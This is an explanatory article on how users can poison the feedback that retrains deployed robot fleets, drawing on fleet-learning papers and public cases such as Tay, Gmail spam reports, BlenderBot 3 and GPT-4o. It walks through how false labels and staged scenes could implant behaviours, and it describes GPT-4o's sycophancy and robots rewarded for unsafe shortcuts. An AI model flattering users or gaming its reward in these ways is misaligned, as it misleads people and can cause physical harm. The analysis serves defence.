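# Malicious and mischievous users retraining deployed robots through their feedback channels

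## How deployed robots learn from the people who use them

A robot's maker usually trains it before delivery, and the robot then behaves the same way until somebody updates it. Some newer fleets keep learning on the job. The company that runs them collects recordings from many robots, along with people's judgements of how each job went, retrains one control program on all of this data, and sends the updated program to every robot. A person who shares a kitchen or a shop floor with one of these robots may therefore influence how robots in other buildings move.

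Feedback poisoning means giving false or staged feedback so that training produces behaviour the company does not want, much as users in 2016 taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse. Carelessness can do similar damage, because a customer who taps "done" after every job just to clear the screen is also sending false reports.

### The parts of a learning robot

Retraining changes the robot's *policy*, the learned program that turns what the robot senses and is asked to do into movements. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) write a policy as π_θ(A | o, g), the probability of a short run of movements A given an observation o (camera images and joint positions) and an instruction g. Training sets θ, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The policy in recent fleets is a *vision-language-action model*, a large neural network that takes in images and a written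 instruction and outputs motor commands.

An *episode* is one attempt at a task, from the start to success, failure or timeout. An *outcome label* is a person's record of whether the episode succeeded or failed. In an *intervention*, a person takes over or corrects the robot partway through. The recordings go into a *replay buffer*, a store of examples that the training program draws on, often using the same ones many times. A *shared policy* is one that the whole fleet runs, so a lesson from one robot reaches all of them.

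The notation also helps distinguish feedback poisoning from tricking a robot once with a misleading command. People often confuse the two. A trick changes the instruction, g, for the robot that receives it and leaves θ unchanged. Poisoning changes θ, so the behaviour continues after the person who caused it has left and spreads with the next update. The bad movement from a trick can still enter the training data if the robot records the episode and somebody marks it as a success.

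### What a user can alter

A *feedback channel* is any route by which a user's behaviour reaches training. Robot researchers have tried many. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, list interventions, preferences, rankings, numerical scores and even the direction of a person's gaze. For a fleet that works among the public, these channels matter most:

| Channel | What the person does | What it can alter in training |
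|---|---|---|
| Outcome label | Marks an episode as a success or failure | The credit that goes to every movement in the episode, or whether the robot copies those movements at all |
| Correction | Takes over and steers the robot | The movements themselves, since the person's own become examples |
| Stop or takeover | Halts the robot, or grabs control at a chosen moment | The standing of whatever the robot did just before, which training may treat as a mistake |
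| Demonstration | Performs a whole task by remote control | The habits the policy starts from, or new ones added later |
| Rating or comparison | Scores an episode, or picks the better of two | A learned scoring rule, which then applies to episodes nobody rated |
| Request or spoken preference | Tells the robot what to do, or how | Which instruction the recorded movements belong to, and which situations the data cover |

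Feedback channels differ greatly in how much a person can convey through them. An outcome label is a single yes or no for an episode that may last five minutes, so a dishonest user can only approve or reject something the robot has already done. To teach it a new bad habit this way, the user must wait for the robot to do it by chance or set up a situation that causes it. A correction can introduce new behavior directly. If a robot takes thirty sets of joint positions a second, the person holding the controls can demonstrate any movement its arms can make.

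A yes or no at the end also doesn't show which of the robot's many movements caused the success or failure, a problem engineers call credit assignment. Physical Intelligence's *π\*0.6* (2025), a robotics company's plain-language account of its method, gives the example of a robot that struggles to fit the coffee holder into an espresso machine because it grasped the holder at the wrong angle earlier. The usual remedy is a *value function*, a second network that estimates how promising each situation is. Movements are then rated by whether they raise or lower that estimate. The value function learns from the outcome labels, so a false label can distort the ratings of movements made minutes before anyone pressed a button.

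### Learning While Deploying

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built one of the fastest versions of this loop in *Learning while Deploying*. They connected 16 two-armed robots from the Chinese manufacturer AgiBot to one central training program and had them do eight tasks. Four robots did the four restocking tasks, which covered grocery shelves, freezers and coolers. The other twelve worked in groups of three, brewing Gongfu tea, making fruit juice, mixing cocktails and packing shoes.

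Before the live loop began, the policy had learned from 652.5 hours of recordings: expert demonstrations, attempts by older policies, and "play" sessions in which an operator deliberately explored ways to fail.

1. A robot receives a short instruction, such as a request to make tea, and acts in one-second runs of 30 small movements.
2. A human operator who thinks the robot needs help may take over. The operator's movements go into the replay buffer as ordinary training data, alongside the robot's own.
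3. The episode ends in success, failure or timeout. Success earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. Nothing along the way earns anything.
4. The robot uploads the complete episode. In an eight-hour test the median wait before the training program could use it was 41 seconds.
5. The training program draws roughly half its examples from the old recordings and half from the new ones. It updates its value estimates first and then the policy.
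6. After every 50 training steps it broadcasts the new policy to all 16 robots. The median delivery took 38 seconds, and each robot loads the new version between episodes.

Four hours of the live stage, or about 60 hours of robot time, raised the average score across the eight tasks from 0.88 to 0.95. A policy that had only imitated demonstrations scored 0.76.

Timing matters to anyone defending such a fleet. Moving data and policies around the loop typically takes well under two minutes, plus the time needed for training. Wang and colleagues take care that no episode is lost in transit, but they describe no step in which a person or program checks whether a label is correct or tests a new policy before it reaches the fleet.

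Suppose, then, that somebody marks one failed episode as a success. The lie enters at step 3, as a 1 where a 0 should be. From there it travels backwards through the value estimates. For each one-second run of movements, the training program computes a target:

target = r + γ³⁰ × (a high-ranking value for the next situation)

Here r is the reward during that second and γ is a discount of 0.9999 per movement. To get the last term, training ranks the values of recorded actions in the next situation and takes one near the top. In live training, the percentile it takes starts at the 90th and moves down where the estimates are uncertain. At first, only the final second of the mislabelled episode is overvalued. Later updates pass some of the gain to the second before it, then to the one before that. Because the discount is mild, a success carried all the way back through a three-minute episode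 still counts for about 0.58 at the first movement.

The harm from a false label depends on how many honest labels cover similar episodes. If many episodes contain the same movement in the same situation, the estimate settles near the share that people marked as successes, and one false mark has little effect. An unusual movement has few honest labels to offset a false one. Wang and colleagues chose their high-ranking target partly to preserve a fleet's rare successes, which plain averaging would obscure. A rare false success has the same form as a rare true one, so the target could preserve it too. The method also holds the policy close to a fixed reference version and, during live training, adjusts only the part of the network that generates movements. Both choices should slow learning from false labels, but Wang and colleagues made them to keep training stable and ran no trial with false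 labels.

A user can also tell the opposite lie by marking a good episode as a failure. This records a 0 instead of a 1 and makes good movements look worthless. It's an easy way to degrade a robot, but it doesn't work well for teaching the robot a particular behavior.

Truthful labels don't prevent a robot from learning unsafe behavior, because the reward depends only on whether the job got done. A robot that spills boiling water over the counter but still serves the tea can earn the full reward of 1. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their framework "does not explicitly model execution safety". A prankster who makes a dangerous method the quickest way to succeed could therefore train the robot to use it while labeling every attempt truthfully.

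### Collective Experience Learning

In 2026, Yu and colleagues ran a fleet six times as large, with up to 96 AgiBot robots, and used outcome labels differently. Researchers at Tsinghua University, AgiBot and the computing company Infinigence AI call the approach Collective Experience Learning. Experts train the first policy with demonstrations and corrections. After that, nobody steers the robots, but human operators reset the scene, watch for safety and mark each episode as a success or a failure.

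Successful episodes go into a shared buffer, and the policy learns to copy the movements in them, without a value function. The training program uses failed episodes only as search queries, to find what the policy should practise more.

The search works like this. The program takes up to three seconds of the failed episode, stopping a third of a second before the recorded end. It compares those moments with every successful episode in the buffer, going by what the cameras saw and how the arms stood, and allows for some difference in speed. It keeps the ten closest stretches, one per episode, and extends each by a second at either end. The movements in those stretches then become more likely to come up in training, by a simple rule:

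new priority = 0.88 × old priority + overlap with the stretches just found

A movement's chance of being selected is its priority divided by the sum of all priorities. If robots keep failing at the same point, the successful ways through that point keep coming up. When the failures stop, the extra emphasis roughly halves over five or six further searches.

In one working day on a phone-packaging task, the 96 robots completed 9,834 episodes. Success rose from 79.2% to 98.3% over 120 test trials. Yu and colleagues ran those trials on two robots that had contributed no training data, so the improvement is good evidence that lessons carry over to robots whose users taught them nothing. They intended this transfer, and it is useful when the lessons are honest. The robots were all the same model doing the same task, so the result does not settle how well lessons transfer between different homes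 or different kinds of robot.

The two kinds of false label have very different effects in this design, and a false success is the more serious. It adds every movement of a failed episode to the pool of examples to copy, with no value function to mark some of them down. The search may then make matters worse, because it looks for "successful" moments that resemble the run-up to a failure, and a failed episode labelled a success contains such moments. Under the matching rule, the next time a robot fails in the same way, the mislabelled episode should rank among the closest matches and gain priority, though Yu and colleagues did not test this.

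Falsely labelling an episode a failure keeps one good episode out of the pool and directs the search at a problem that does not exist, so the policy practises the wrong thing for a while. The false label cannot add a bad movement to the pool, but it can still hurt performance. In a trial with 16 robots, switching the search off and practising all successes equally cut the success rate from 86.7% to 64.2%. How practice time is divided therefore matters, and anyone who can end an episode and call it a failure has some influence over that division.

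Yu and colleagues closed the correction channel after the first stage because experts who can take over a robot are scarce, and a growing fleet would need ever more of them. Closing it also stops people from directly specifying the robot's movements. Labels are easier to provide, but they still require people. Outside the lunch break, the fleet finished 24 episodes a minute, and a human had to judge every one. Staff can do this in a laboratory, but in a private home the customer would be best placed to do it.

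### When a correction counts as correct

Two other systems show how much trust engineers have placed in the person who takes over.

Physical Intelligence's method, RECAP, combines demonstrations, outcome labels and corrections. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026), in *π\*0.6*, used it to train robots to make espresso, assemble boxes and fold laundry. A value function tags the robot's own movements as better or worse, and the policy learns from both kinds. At work, the robot always runs with the "better" tag. The system also gives this tag to every expert correction, regardless of how the value function would rate it. Amin and colleagues concede that human operators cannot guarantee the best behaviour, but the shortcut is reasonable with trained experts. If members of the public made the corrections, the system would automatically tag malicious ones as "better" too.

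One of their experiments also shows that outcome labels alone, without any corrections, can change a specific habit. They wanted shirts folded with the collar centred and facing up, and they started each episode with the shirt laid out so that the existing policy often got it wrong. People judged the results by this stricter standard, and over two rounds of 600 episodes each, the policy reached a 97% success rate. Every label in that experiment pushed the policy in the same direction. A few trolls (users who mislead on purpose) among many honest users could send only a far weaker signal.

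RECAP is slower than Learning While Deploying. It collects a batch of episodes, retrains, and repeats. Amin and colleagues start each round from the original pretrained network to avoid gradual drift. Somebody could inspect each batch before retraining. Because each round starts from the original network, deleting a bad batch and retraining also removes what the robot learned from it, as long as the same behavior doesn't appear in later recordings.

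Sirius, a 2022 system by Liu and colleagues, used human takeovers as a training signal. A person watched the robot work and took control when it seemed about to fail. Training gave extra weight to the person's movements and treated the robot's movements just before the takeover as poor, on the assumption that the person had good reason to stop trusting it. With a competent observer, this is a clever way to get feedback without asking for it, and Liu and colleagues reported a 27% gain in success on real robots over the best earlier methods. But someone who takes control for fun while the robot is doing well marks good behaviour as bad just by taking over.

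### Who gives the feedback today

Customers did not supply the labels in these studies. Staff operators labelled the episodes in Collective Experience Learning. At Physical Intelligence, human annotators judged the test runs and expert teleoperators made the corrections, even when the robot was folding laundry in a real home. In Sirius, a human operator whose job was to monitor the robot made the corrections. Wang and colleagues used operators to intervene and trained evaluators to score the tests. They do not specify who labelled the training episodes, but they describe no role for customers. The success rates therefore come from people who wanted the robots to do well and knew what success looked like.

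The companies hope to learn from ordinary use. In *Learning while Deploying* (2026), its own summary of the 16-robot project, the manufacturer AGIBOT looks forward to training data from homes, stores and factories. Physical Intelligence expects robots' own experience to become perhaps the largest source of data, while experts still provide demonstrations and coaching.

Among home robot makers, 1X has made some of the broadest statements about learning from use. Its humanoid, NEO, runs on a vision-language-action model called Redwood. According to *Redwood AI* (2025), the model trains on both successes and failures, "allowing NEO to learn from every interaction". 1X tells buyers on its product page that the robot gains new abilities with continued use, and described NEO in a January 2026 press release as improving from data it collects itself. The company's FAQ, as quoted in TechRadar's *Neo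 robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, adds that data from real-world tasks goes into NEO's "base intelligence" and that owners can opt out.

Together, these statements show that recordings from homes can help train a model that other owners' robots will run, but not that an owner's opinion affects the training. They leave unspecified who decides whether an episode was a success, and whether a scolding, a thumbs-up or a push on the stop button ever reaches the training data. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) doesn't cover this either, since it applies to the company's website and does not mention robot recordings. Readers can use the table of channels above as a list of questions for the maker of a product like this.

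The company Tau already sells a different arrangement, in which its own operators control a humanoid robot remotely. In MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026), a reporter describes having the robot clean an apartment while operators a few miles away drove it and watched through its cameras. Tau is open about the remote operation, and it keeps the price low because it wants the data. The recorded movements come from Tau's operators. Customers provide the rooms, the objects and the mess, so they can stage a scene but can't directly control the robot's arms.

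## What happened when the public taught chatbots, recommender systems and filters

In the studies so far, paid staff gave the robots labels and corrections. Online services opened their feedback channels to the public years ago, so they have a longer record of how people use them. The useful details in each case are which channel was open, what people did with it, how soon the harm showed and what the operator changed.

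### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a 19-year-old American, on Twitter on March 23, 2016. Anyone on Twitter could talk to Tay, and Microsoft wanted it to pick up language from those conversations. Within hours some users were sending it racist and sexist slogans, and it was posting similar ones. Microsoft deleted some of these posts, then suspended the account within 16 hours of launch. By then Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times.

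In eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, a Microsoft spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". The next day Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, apologised and wrote that Tay would return only when the company could better anticipate malicious intent.

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of attacks on training data, gives Tay as an example of poisoning, but only some of the evidence fits. Many of the offensive tweets came from people who told Tay to "repeat after me" and then dictated a sentence. That is closer to a one-off trick than to poisoning, because it may not have changed the model. (Nobody outside Microsoft knows whether its engineers built the repeating in or Tay picked it up from users.) Other tweets weren't dictated, such as Tay's reply when someone asked whether the Holocaust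 had happened: "It was made up". Tay might have learned that from users during the day or from text that Microsoft used before launch. eWeek reported that the account began by parroting people and ended up generating offensive posts of its own. That sequence suggests learning, but without Microsoft's training records outsiders can't tell how much of the abuse Tay learned and how much it only repeated.

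An operator can stop the parroting by removing one command. But if the model has learned the abuse, deleting the tweets does not fix it, and the operator has to retrain the model or go back to an earlier version.

Microsoft had expected some trouble and gave Tay safe, prepared answers on a few sensitive subjects, such as the police killing of Eric Garner, but these covered only the subjects somebody had thought of in advance. The company also had reason for confidence, because its Chinese chatbot Xiaoice had held more than 40 million conversations since late 2014, apparently without a major incident. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites the contrast between the two bots as a sign that trolls behave differently from one deployment to another. A robot company that tests its feedback buttons with friendly early customers could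 make the same mistake of expecting later users to behave as well.

A week after the shutdown, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing. It tweeted about drugs, then got stuck repeating "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second to more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft took it down again and released a different chatbot, Zo, that December.

### Votes that took effect automatically

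In 2010, Facebook was asking its users to translate the site's buttons and messages into their own languages and to vote on one another's suggestions. According to Softpedia's *Turkish system messages poisoned with bad words* (2010), a suggestion with enough votes replaced the existing text automatically. Members of the Turkish forum Inci Sözlük noticed this and asked everyone there to vote for obscene translations. On July 28, Turkish users who messaged somebody offline saw an error message that insulted their anatomy, and the label on the "like" button had been replaced with a swear word.

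Facebook restored the old text the same day. Rik Ferguson, a security consultant quoted in The Register's *Turkish pranksters load Facebook Translate with swears* (2010), advised services to check user contributions before publishing them. The following January, The Register (2011) reported that pranksters had voted in more bogus translations, this time with ordinary users joining in for fun.

The system simply counted votes, without machine learning, which makes it easy to see the weak assumption that people vote independently. A translation is probably good if 500 strangers each decide that it is, but 500 votes prompted by one forum post give Facebook about as much information as the post itself. The accounts could all belong to real people, in which case a search for fake accounts would find nothing.

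People often cite Google Translate as a similar case, but nobody has shown that vandals caused its best-known errors. Users can rate its translations or suggest better ones, as Google's *Submit Translate feedback* explains. At one point the service translated "Russia" as "Mordor", the evil realm in *The Lord of the Rings*, and the name of Russia's foreign minister as "sad little horse". Michael Shoukry, a security expert at the firm FireEye, told HowStuffWorks that the words showed intent and that a hacker could have posed as a helpful contributor, but that a few pranksters couldn't have managed it. Google called the errors a technical glitch.

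The software learned from text across the web, so a third possibility is that enough people wrote "Mordor" when they meant Russia for it to pick up the habit without anyone using the feedback form. In 2019 the service turned a sentence about being sad to see Hong Kong become part of China into a happy one. Google again pointed to patterns in existing translations, according to Rappler. An operator can tell which explanation is right only if it has recorded where each piece of training data came from.

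### False reports to spam filters

Gmail users can report that a legitimate message was wrongly sent to the spam folder, and spammers can use the same feature. Bursztein (2018) writes in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly report huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts to skew its spam filter this way between late November 2017 and early 2018.

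Spammers aim to shift the boundary between what the filter accepts and what it blocks. Suppose users have reported 1,000 messages containing a certain phrase, 950 of them as spam and the rest as legitimate. A filter that relied on those reports would treat the phrase as a strong sign of spam. If spammers then send 2,000 messages containing the phrase to accounts they control and report them all as legitimate, the share reported as spam drops from 95% to about 32%. Billions of honest reports about other messages don't correct this, because those messages don't contain the phrase.

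Gmail's actual filter is harder to manipulate because it combines several classifiers (programs that sort messages into categories) with a system that tracks senders' reputations. Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research team, describes the attacks as attempts and doesn't report whether any of them let more spam through.

Firmer evidence of damage comes from a laboratory. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley attacked SpamBayes, a spam filter that learned from its users' mail. An attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the filter useless. The researchers also found a narrower attack that stopped a chosen victim from receiving particular emails. The first attack would soon annoy everybody and prompt a repair, but the second could go unnoticed for a long time because the filter would keep working well on almost all other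 mail.

Bursztein recommends three precautions against false reports:

- Keep any small group of users or internet addresses from supplying a large part of the training data, for instance by limiting how many reports count from each user.
- Run the new filter alongside the old one on the same mail and see how much has changed.
- Refuse to release a filter that fails a fixed set of known attacks and normal messages.

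He also describes how limiting what each account can do leads attackers to buy more accounts, which are sold on a busy black market.

### Recommenders, ratings and search results

A recommender system chooses what to show each person, often based on what people with similar tastes liked. This leaves it open to *shilling*, in which an attacker creates fake profiles to push a product up or down in the recommendations. To promote a film, for example, the attacker has the fake users rate popular films much as real viewers do, so that their tastes appear ordinary, and give the promoted film five stars.

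When films are scored by a plain average, those with the fewest ratings are the easiest to manipulate. If a film has ten honest ratings of two stars each, ten fake five-star ratings raise its average from 2 to 3.5. If it has 10,000 honest two-star ratings, the same ten fakes raise its average to only about 2.003.

Search engines have the same weakness where honest material is scarce. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* describes extremists who uploaded pictures of portable ovens on wheels and labelled them "Jewish baby strollers" so that Google's image search would connect the two. Few people had an innocent reason to upload a picture under that phrase, which probably made the manipulation easier. A robot's unusual movements also receive few honest labels, so false ones have more influence.

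In 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in the Apple and Google app stores to lower its ranking. Bursztein calls this turning feedback into a weapon, and expects it wherever an operator punishes something because users complained about it. He advises checking that complaints are genuine and combining them with other evidence before acting. He adds that the person who benefits from fake approval may have had nothing to do with it. Google has seen attackers put fake likes on innocent people's content, either to cover their own tracks or to get those people penalised. A robot company that automatically cut off any household with suspicious labels could be tricked into punishing innocent households in the same way.

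People can also manipulate these systems without fake accounts. *Data Leverage* (2020), a paper about how the public can gain bargaining power over technology companies, lists random clicking and false profile details among the options. It also describes a hypothetical website that tells volunteers which items to interact with to mislead a recommender. The people involved would be real customers with a grievance, and many would think they were in the right. Workers who object to sharing a warehouse with robots could organise in the same way.

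### BlenderBot 3's first users

Meta's researchers planned for trolls when they put the chatbot BlenderBot 3 on a public website in 2022. Adults in the United States could talk to the bot and give any reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A thumbs-down opened a short menu of reasons, such as "off topic" or "rude", and the bot might then ask what it should have said. In its launch announcement, *BlenderBot 3*, Meta acknowledged that some users would have bad intentions and promised learning methods that could tell helpful feedback from harmful.

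Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) explain in *BlenderBot 3* that Meta would collect conversations and retrain the bot in large batches instead of on the spot, which left time to clean the data first. A safety program also screened both sides of each conversation and made the bot change the subject when it detected something offensive.

Ju and colleagues had three paid raters judge each of 527 messages that people had typed in 81 of these conversations. By majority vote, 31% of the messages were poor. Of the poor messages, 42% were rude or inappropriate, which is about 13% of all the messages. The other poor messages, 18% of the total, were mostly off topic or nonsensical. Careless or uninterested users may have produced more of the poor messages than hostile users did. People who sent one unsafe message were more likely to send others, which gave the researchers a reason to judge users as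 well as single messages.

These percentages describe what people said to the bot and are weak evidence of how honestly they rated it. In a robot fleet, the closest equivalent to typed messages is demonstrations and corrections, because a system that copies its users will learn to do what they do. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings resemble outcome labels. The 31% is therefore not an estimate of the share of false labels to expect from the public.

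Users gave a thumbs up or thumbs down to only about 7% of the replies from the largest version of the bot. For a smaller version, Shuster and colleagues asked paid raters to judge replies that users had already rated. The raters agreed with 70% of the likes and 79% of the dislikes.

The scoring rule makes it doubtful that 30% of the likes were false. Three raters saw each reply, and a single dislike was enough for it to count as disliked. If each rater independently had a 10% chance of disliking a good reply, 27% of good replies would be counted as disliked (1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27). The rule alone could account for most of the disagreement. Shuster and colleagues left open whether trolls caused any of it.

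Meta planned to respond by filtering the training data user by user, and Ju and colleagues built a benchmark called SafetyMix to compare ways to do this. The figures for typed messages come from only 81 conversations, although the 7% is based on 9,197 of the bot's replies. In both cases the users had clicked through to a research demo, many of them perhaps because they were curious about what they could make it say. People who buy a robot to wash their dishes may behave better, though others in the household, such as a bored teenager, may not.

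### Flattery without an attacker

In April 2025, ordinary users' feedback about what they liked helped make ChatGPT worse. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind the chatbot, the new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this tendency to please users *sycophancy*. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

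OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how user ratings may have helped make a ChatGPT update more flattering. During training, the model writes answers, several scoring systems rate them, and the model becomes more likely to give the kinds of answer that score well. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been holding flattery in check.

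A made-up example shows how that can happen. Give each answer a total score:

total = w₁ × quality + w₂ × user approval

Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If only quality counts, the honest answer wins by 0.8 to 0.6. With weights of 0.6 on quality and 0.4 on approval, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. Every user told the truth about what they liked, so the error comes from the weights the company chose.

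The ratings probably contributed to the problem, but OpenAI doesn't claim that they would have caused it alone. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24 and finished it on Friday. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it quickly reduced the harm by changing the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

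Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests, had experts try the model, and gave it to a small group of users to compare with the old one. The automated tests looked good, but none of those used to decide on release measured flattery. The user comparison also looked good, partly because it relied on signals such as thumbs-up ratings, and a model trained to earn approval tends to score well on those. Some of the experts said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users in the trial liked it.

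The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might cause, and no malicious user was involved here. A troll filter wouldn't have helped either, because the feedback came from honest people using the buttons as intended. OpenAI afterwards added tests for sycophancy, decided that behaviour problems could stop a release even when the metrics looked good, and promised to give more weight to what expert testers notice.

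Timing was also a problem, because people rate an answer when they read it, before they know how the advice will turn out. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Robot owners will have the same difficulty. An owner may approve of a robot that clears the table in half the time, and only later find that it has been stacking glasses where a child can pull them down.

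### What changes when the learner is a robot

Facebook let votes change its website without anyone reviewing them. The robot fleet in *Learning while Deploying* is similar, as the paper describes no check on the labels before a new policy goes out. A delay gives the operator a chance to look, but OpenAI had that chance and missed the problem because one of its main tests used the same kind of evidence as the training. A robot company that uses customers' success marks both to train a new policy and to judge it has the same blind spot.

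The largest difference between these systems and robots is that robots can cause physical harm. Microsoft could delete a tweet and Facebook could restore a sentence, but a burn can't be undone. OpenAI monitored real use for two days after the release before acting, which is a reasonable way to catch flattery but a poor way to catch a robot that has learned to carry boiling water too fast. Last-moment filters are also harder to build for robots. BlenderBot 3 could change the subject when its safety program flagged a reply, but a robot that freezes halfway through lifting a pan may drop it.

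Robots also learn from far fewer examples, and each one takes time and equipment. The 96 robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience* together finished 24 episodes a minute, or one every four minutes per robot. At that pace, a person with one robot could label 120 episodes in an eight-hour day, while a forum member could vote on a Facebook translation in seconds. Flooding a fleet with false labels should therefore be slow and expensive, as long as the company only accepts labels that come with a genuine recording from a robot. If customers can send labels through an app without that check, the attack becomes quick and easy again.

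The scarcity also helps attackers, because there are fewer honest examples to outweigh the bad ones. Physical Intelligence used 1,200 episodes to change how a robot folded shirts. Ten people with a robot each could record that many in a day at the pace above. They would have less effect than the company's staff did, because honest users would be supplying episodes too, but the attack wouldn't need a large crowd.

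Robot companies can check some user feedback against sensor data, whereas chatbot companies usually have nothing to compare a thumbs-up with. When a user says that the robot put the cup on the shelf, the robot's cameras may show the cup on the floor. Force sensors in the arms could show that a job marked successful included a collision. The check works for facts that the robot can observe, but much less well for preferences, such as how close it should come to a person in a narrow hallway. Users can also evade the check by staging a scene, because the video and the truthful label will agree.

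Bad behaviour by a robot may also take longer to notice. Tay posted its abuse in public, and the users who provoked it had good reason to share the results. A home robot might misbehave only when a drawer is open and someone is standing on the left, and there may be nobody watching who knows what it did last month.

The table sets out the confirmed cases, with the robot feedback channel that each most resembles.

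| Case | Open channel | What people did | How soon harm showed | What the operator changed or advised | Closest robot channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Public conversation | Dictated abuse and fed it slogans | Within hours | Deleted posts, shut it down within 16 hours, later released Zo | Request or spoken preference |
| Facebook translations, 2010 | Suggestions and votes | Organised votes on a forum | The same day | Restored the text, but pranksters succeeded again in January 2011 | Correction, with other users' ratings |
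| Gmail, 2017–18 | "Not spam" reports | Reported spam as legitimate in bulk | No successful attack reported | Bursztein advises limits per user, comparison with the old filter and a fixed test set | Outcome label |
| CNN app, 2017 | Star ratings | Left thousands of one-star ratings | Effect on ranking not reported | Bursztein advises against penalties based on ratings alone | Rating |
| BlenderBot 3, 2022 | Conversation, thumbs and written comments | Typed poor messages 31% of the time in a small sample | No harm from retraining reported at launch | Planned to filter training data by user | Demonstration and rating |
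| GPT-4o, 2025 | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | Rated answers honestly | Clear two days after full release | Restored the old version, added flattery tests, let behaviour problems block a release | Rating |

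## What people do to robots in public places

People misled Tay and Facebook's translation system by typing. Someone who meets a robot in a mall or on a pavement can also block it, shove it or take what it is carrying. Researchers have observed this behaviour for more than a decade, but mostly with robots that weren't learning from the public. So their studies are good evidence of how people treat robots, but much weaker evidence of what a robot would learn from that treatment.

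### Children in an Osaka shopping mall

Some of the most detailed observations come from a shopping complex in Osaka, where Japanese researchers sent out a remotely operated robot called Robovie 2. When someone stood in front of it, the robot politely asked them to step aside, and if they didn't move, it went the other way. *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*, an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, describes how children responded. Some blocked the robot on purpose, and a few went on to punch, kick and shake it. One child called it an idiot eight times. A couple of times, a child hit it on the head with a bottle. Most of this happened when children were in groups with no adult nearby.

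Over 13 days, the researchers interviewed 23 children aged 5 to 9 who had seriously abused the robot. Most said they were curious about its reactions or enjoyed abusing it. Seventeen of them (74%) described the robot as human-like and three (13%) as machine-like. About half thought their behaviour was stressful or painful for it, so pleas for sympathy from a robot may not stop these children.

The researchers chose these 23 children because they had attacked the robot, so the interviews can't show what share of children attack robots. They also can't show that a human-like appearance provokes abuse, because children who left the robot alone may have thought it human-like too. The motive still matters for a learning fleet, because a child who wants to see what a robot does next will probably try something, watch, and try it again, which would leave the fleet with many similar recordings from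 one afternoon.

The team also built a statistical model that estimated the risk of abuse from how long people had been interacting with the robot, how crowded the area was, and whether the people nearby were taller or shorter than 1.4 metres. When the risk was high, the robot headed for a busier area or a taller person, so that an adult might step in. This reduced the abuse in a trial in the real mall.

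The escape rule also interrupted the robot's work. Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda (2024), in *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse*, point out that a robot can't do its main job while it is escaping. An operator who counted only kicks and insults would call the rule a success even if the robot finished fewer errands.

### How children encourage one another

In *Process of Escalating Robot Abuse in Children*, Yamada, Kanda and Tomita (2023) traced how nine children went from first approaching a robot to seriously abusing it. They divided the process into four stages: approach, mild abuse, physical abuse and severe abuse. They then looked for the same pattern in more recordings.

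In 12 hours of recordings, 522 children visited the area. Children were more likely to approach the robot if other children were there, to start mild abuse if another child was doing it, and to hit or kick the robot if another child had. A further 40 hours of recordings included 363 children who physically abused the robot. Their abuse tended to get worse when another child joined in or somebody encouraged them.

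That is about nine physical abusers an hour, which is a lot for an operator to deal with. We shouldn't expect the same rate elsewhere, because a study of how abuse escalates needs recordings with plenty of abuse. The links between children's behaviour are only correlations, and friends who arrive together may be rowdy for the same reason, such as having just got out of school.

Five children who take turns kicking a robot are not judging it independently, just as the forum members who voted together for obscene translations on Facebook were not judging those independently.

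Since a crowd of children is hard to stop, Yamada and colleagues suggested preventing the first child's first abusive act. Nishiwaki and colleagues tried to do this by making a robot act angry. They gave it an anger score from 0 to 100, which rose by 2 points for every second a child blocked the robot and fell by half a point for every second nobody did. The robot showed mild anger at 65 and strong anger at 95. If the score started at zero, a child had to block the robot for about 33 seconds to get the mild reaction and about 48 seconds to get the strong one.

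The researchers compared three styles of anger in a laboratory experiment with children. "Furious" anger, in which the robot raised its voice, turned from side to side and swung its arm, reduced how often children blocked it, but quiet anger and scolding did not. The experiment dealt with one child's behaviour at a time, so the result may not hold for a group in a mall. Children who came to see a reaction might also like the furious one best.

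People designed this anger and chose its limits. A robot that learned for itself how to get past obstructions could develop similar behaviour without those limits. If it were rewarded only for finishing its route, and swinging an arm cleared the corridor, training would favour swinging the arm.

### Adults, protesters and helpers

Adults do some of this too. *Too good to be true* (2024), a study of how people respond to free gifts from robots, placed a small humanoid called Nao among people who didn't know they were in an experiment. Several people, including adults of student age, stole from the robot or handled it aggressively. Nobody did this to the human in the same role. The robot asked its abusers to stop, with mixed results, and the study warns that such a request may encourage people who find it funny. Far more people (388) ignored the robot, compared with 17 who ignored the human.

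Yamada and colleagues also cite news reports of police arresting drunk men, one for kicking a SoftBank robot in Japan in 2015 and another for knocking over a security robot in Silicon Valley in 2017.

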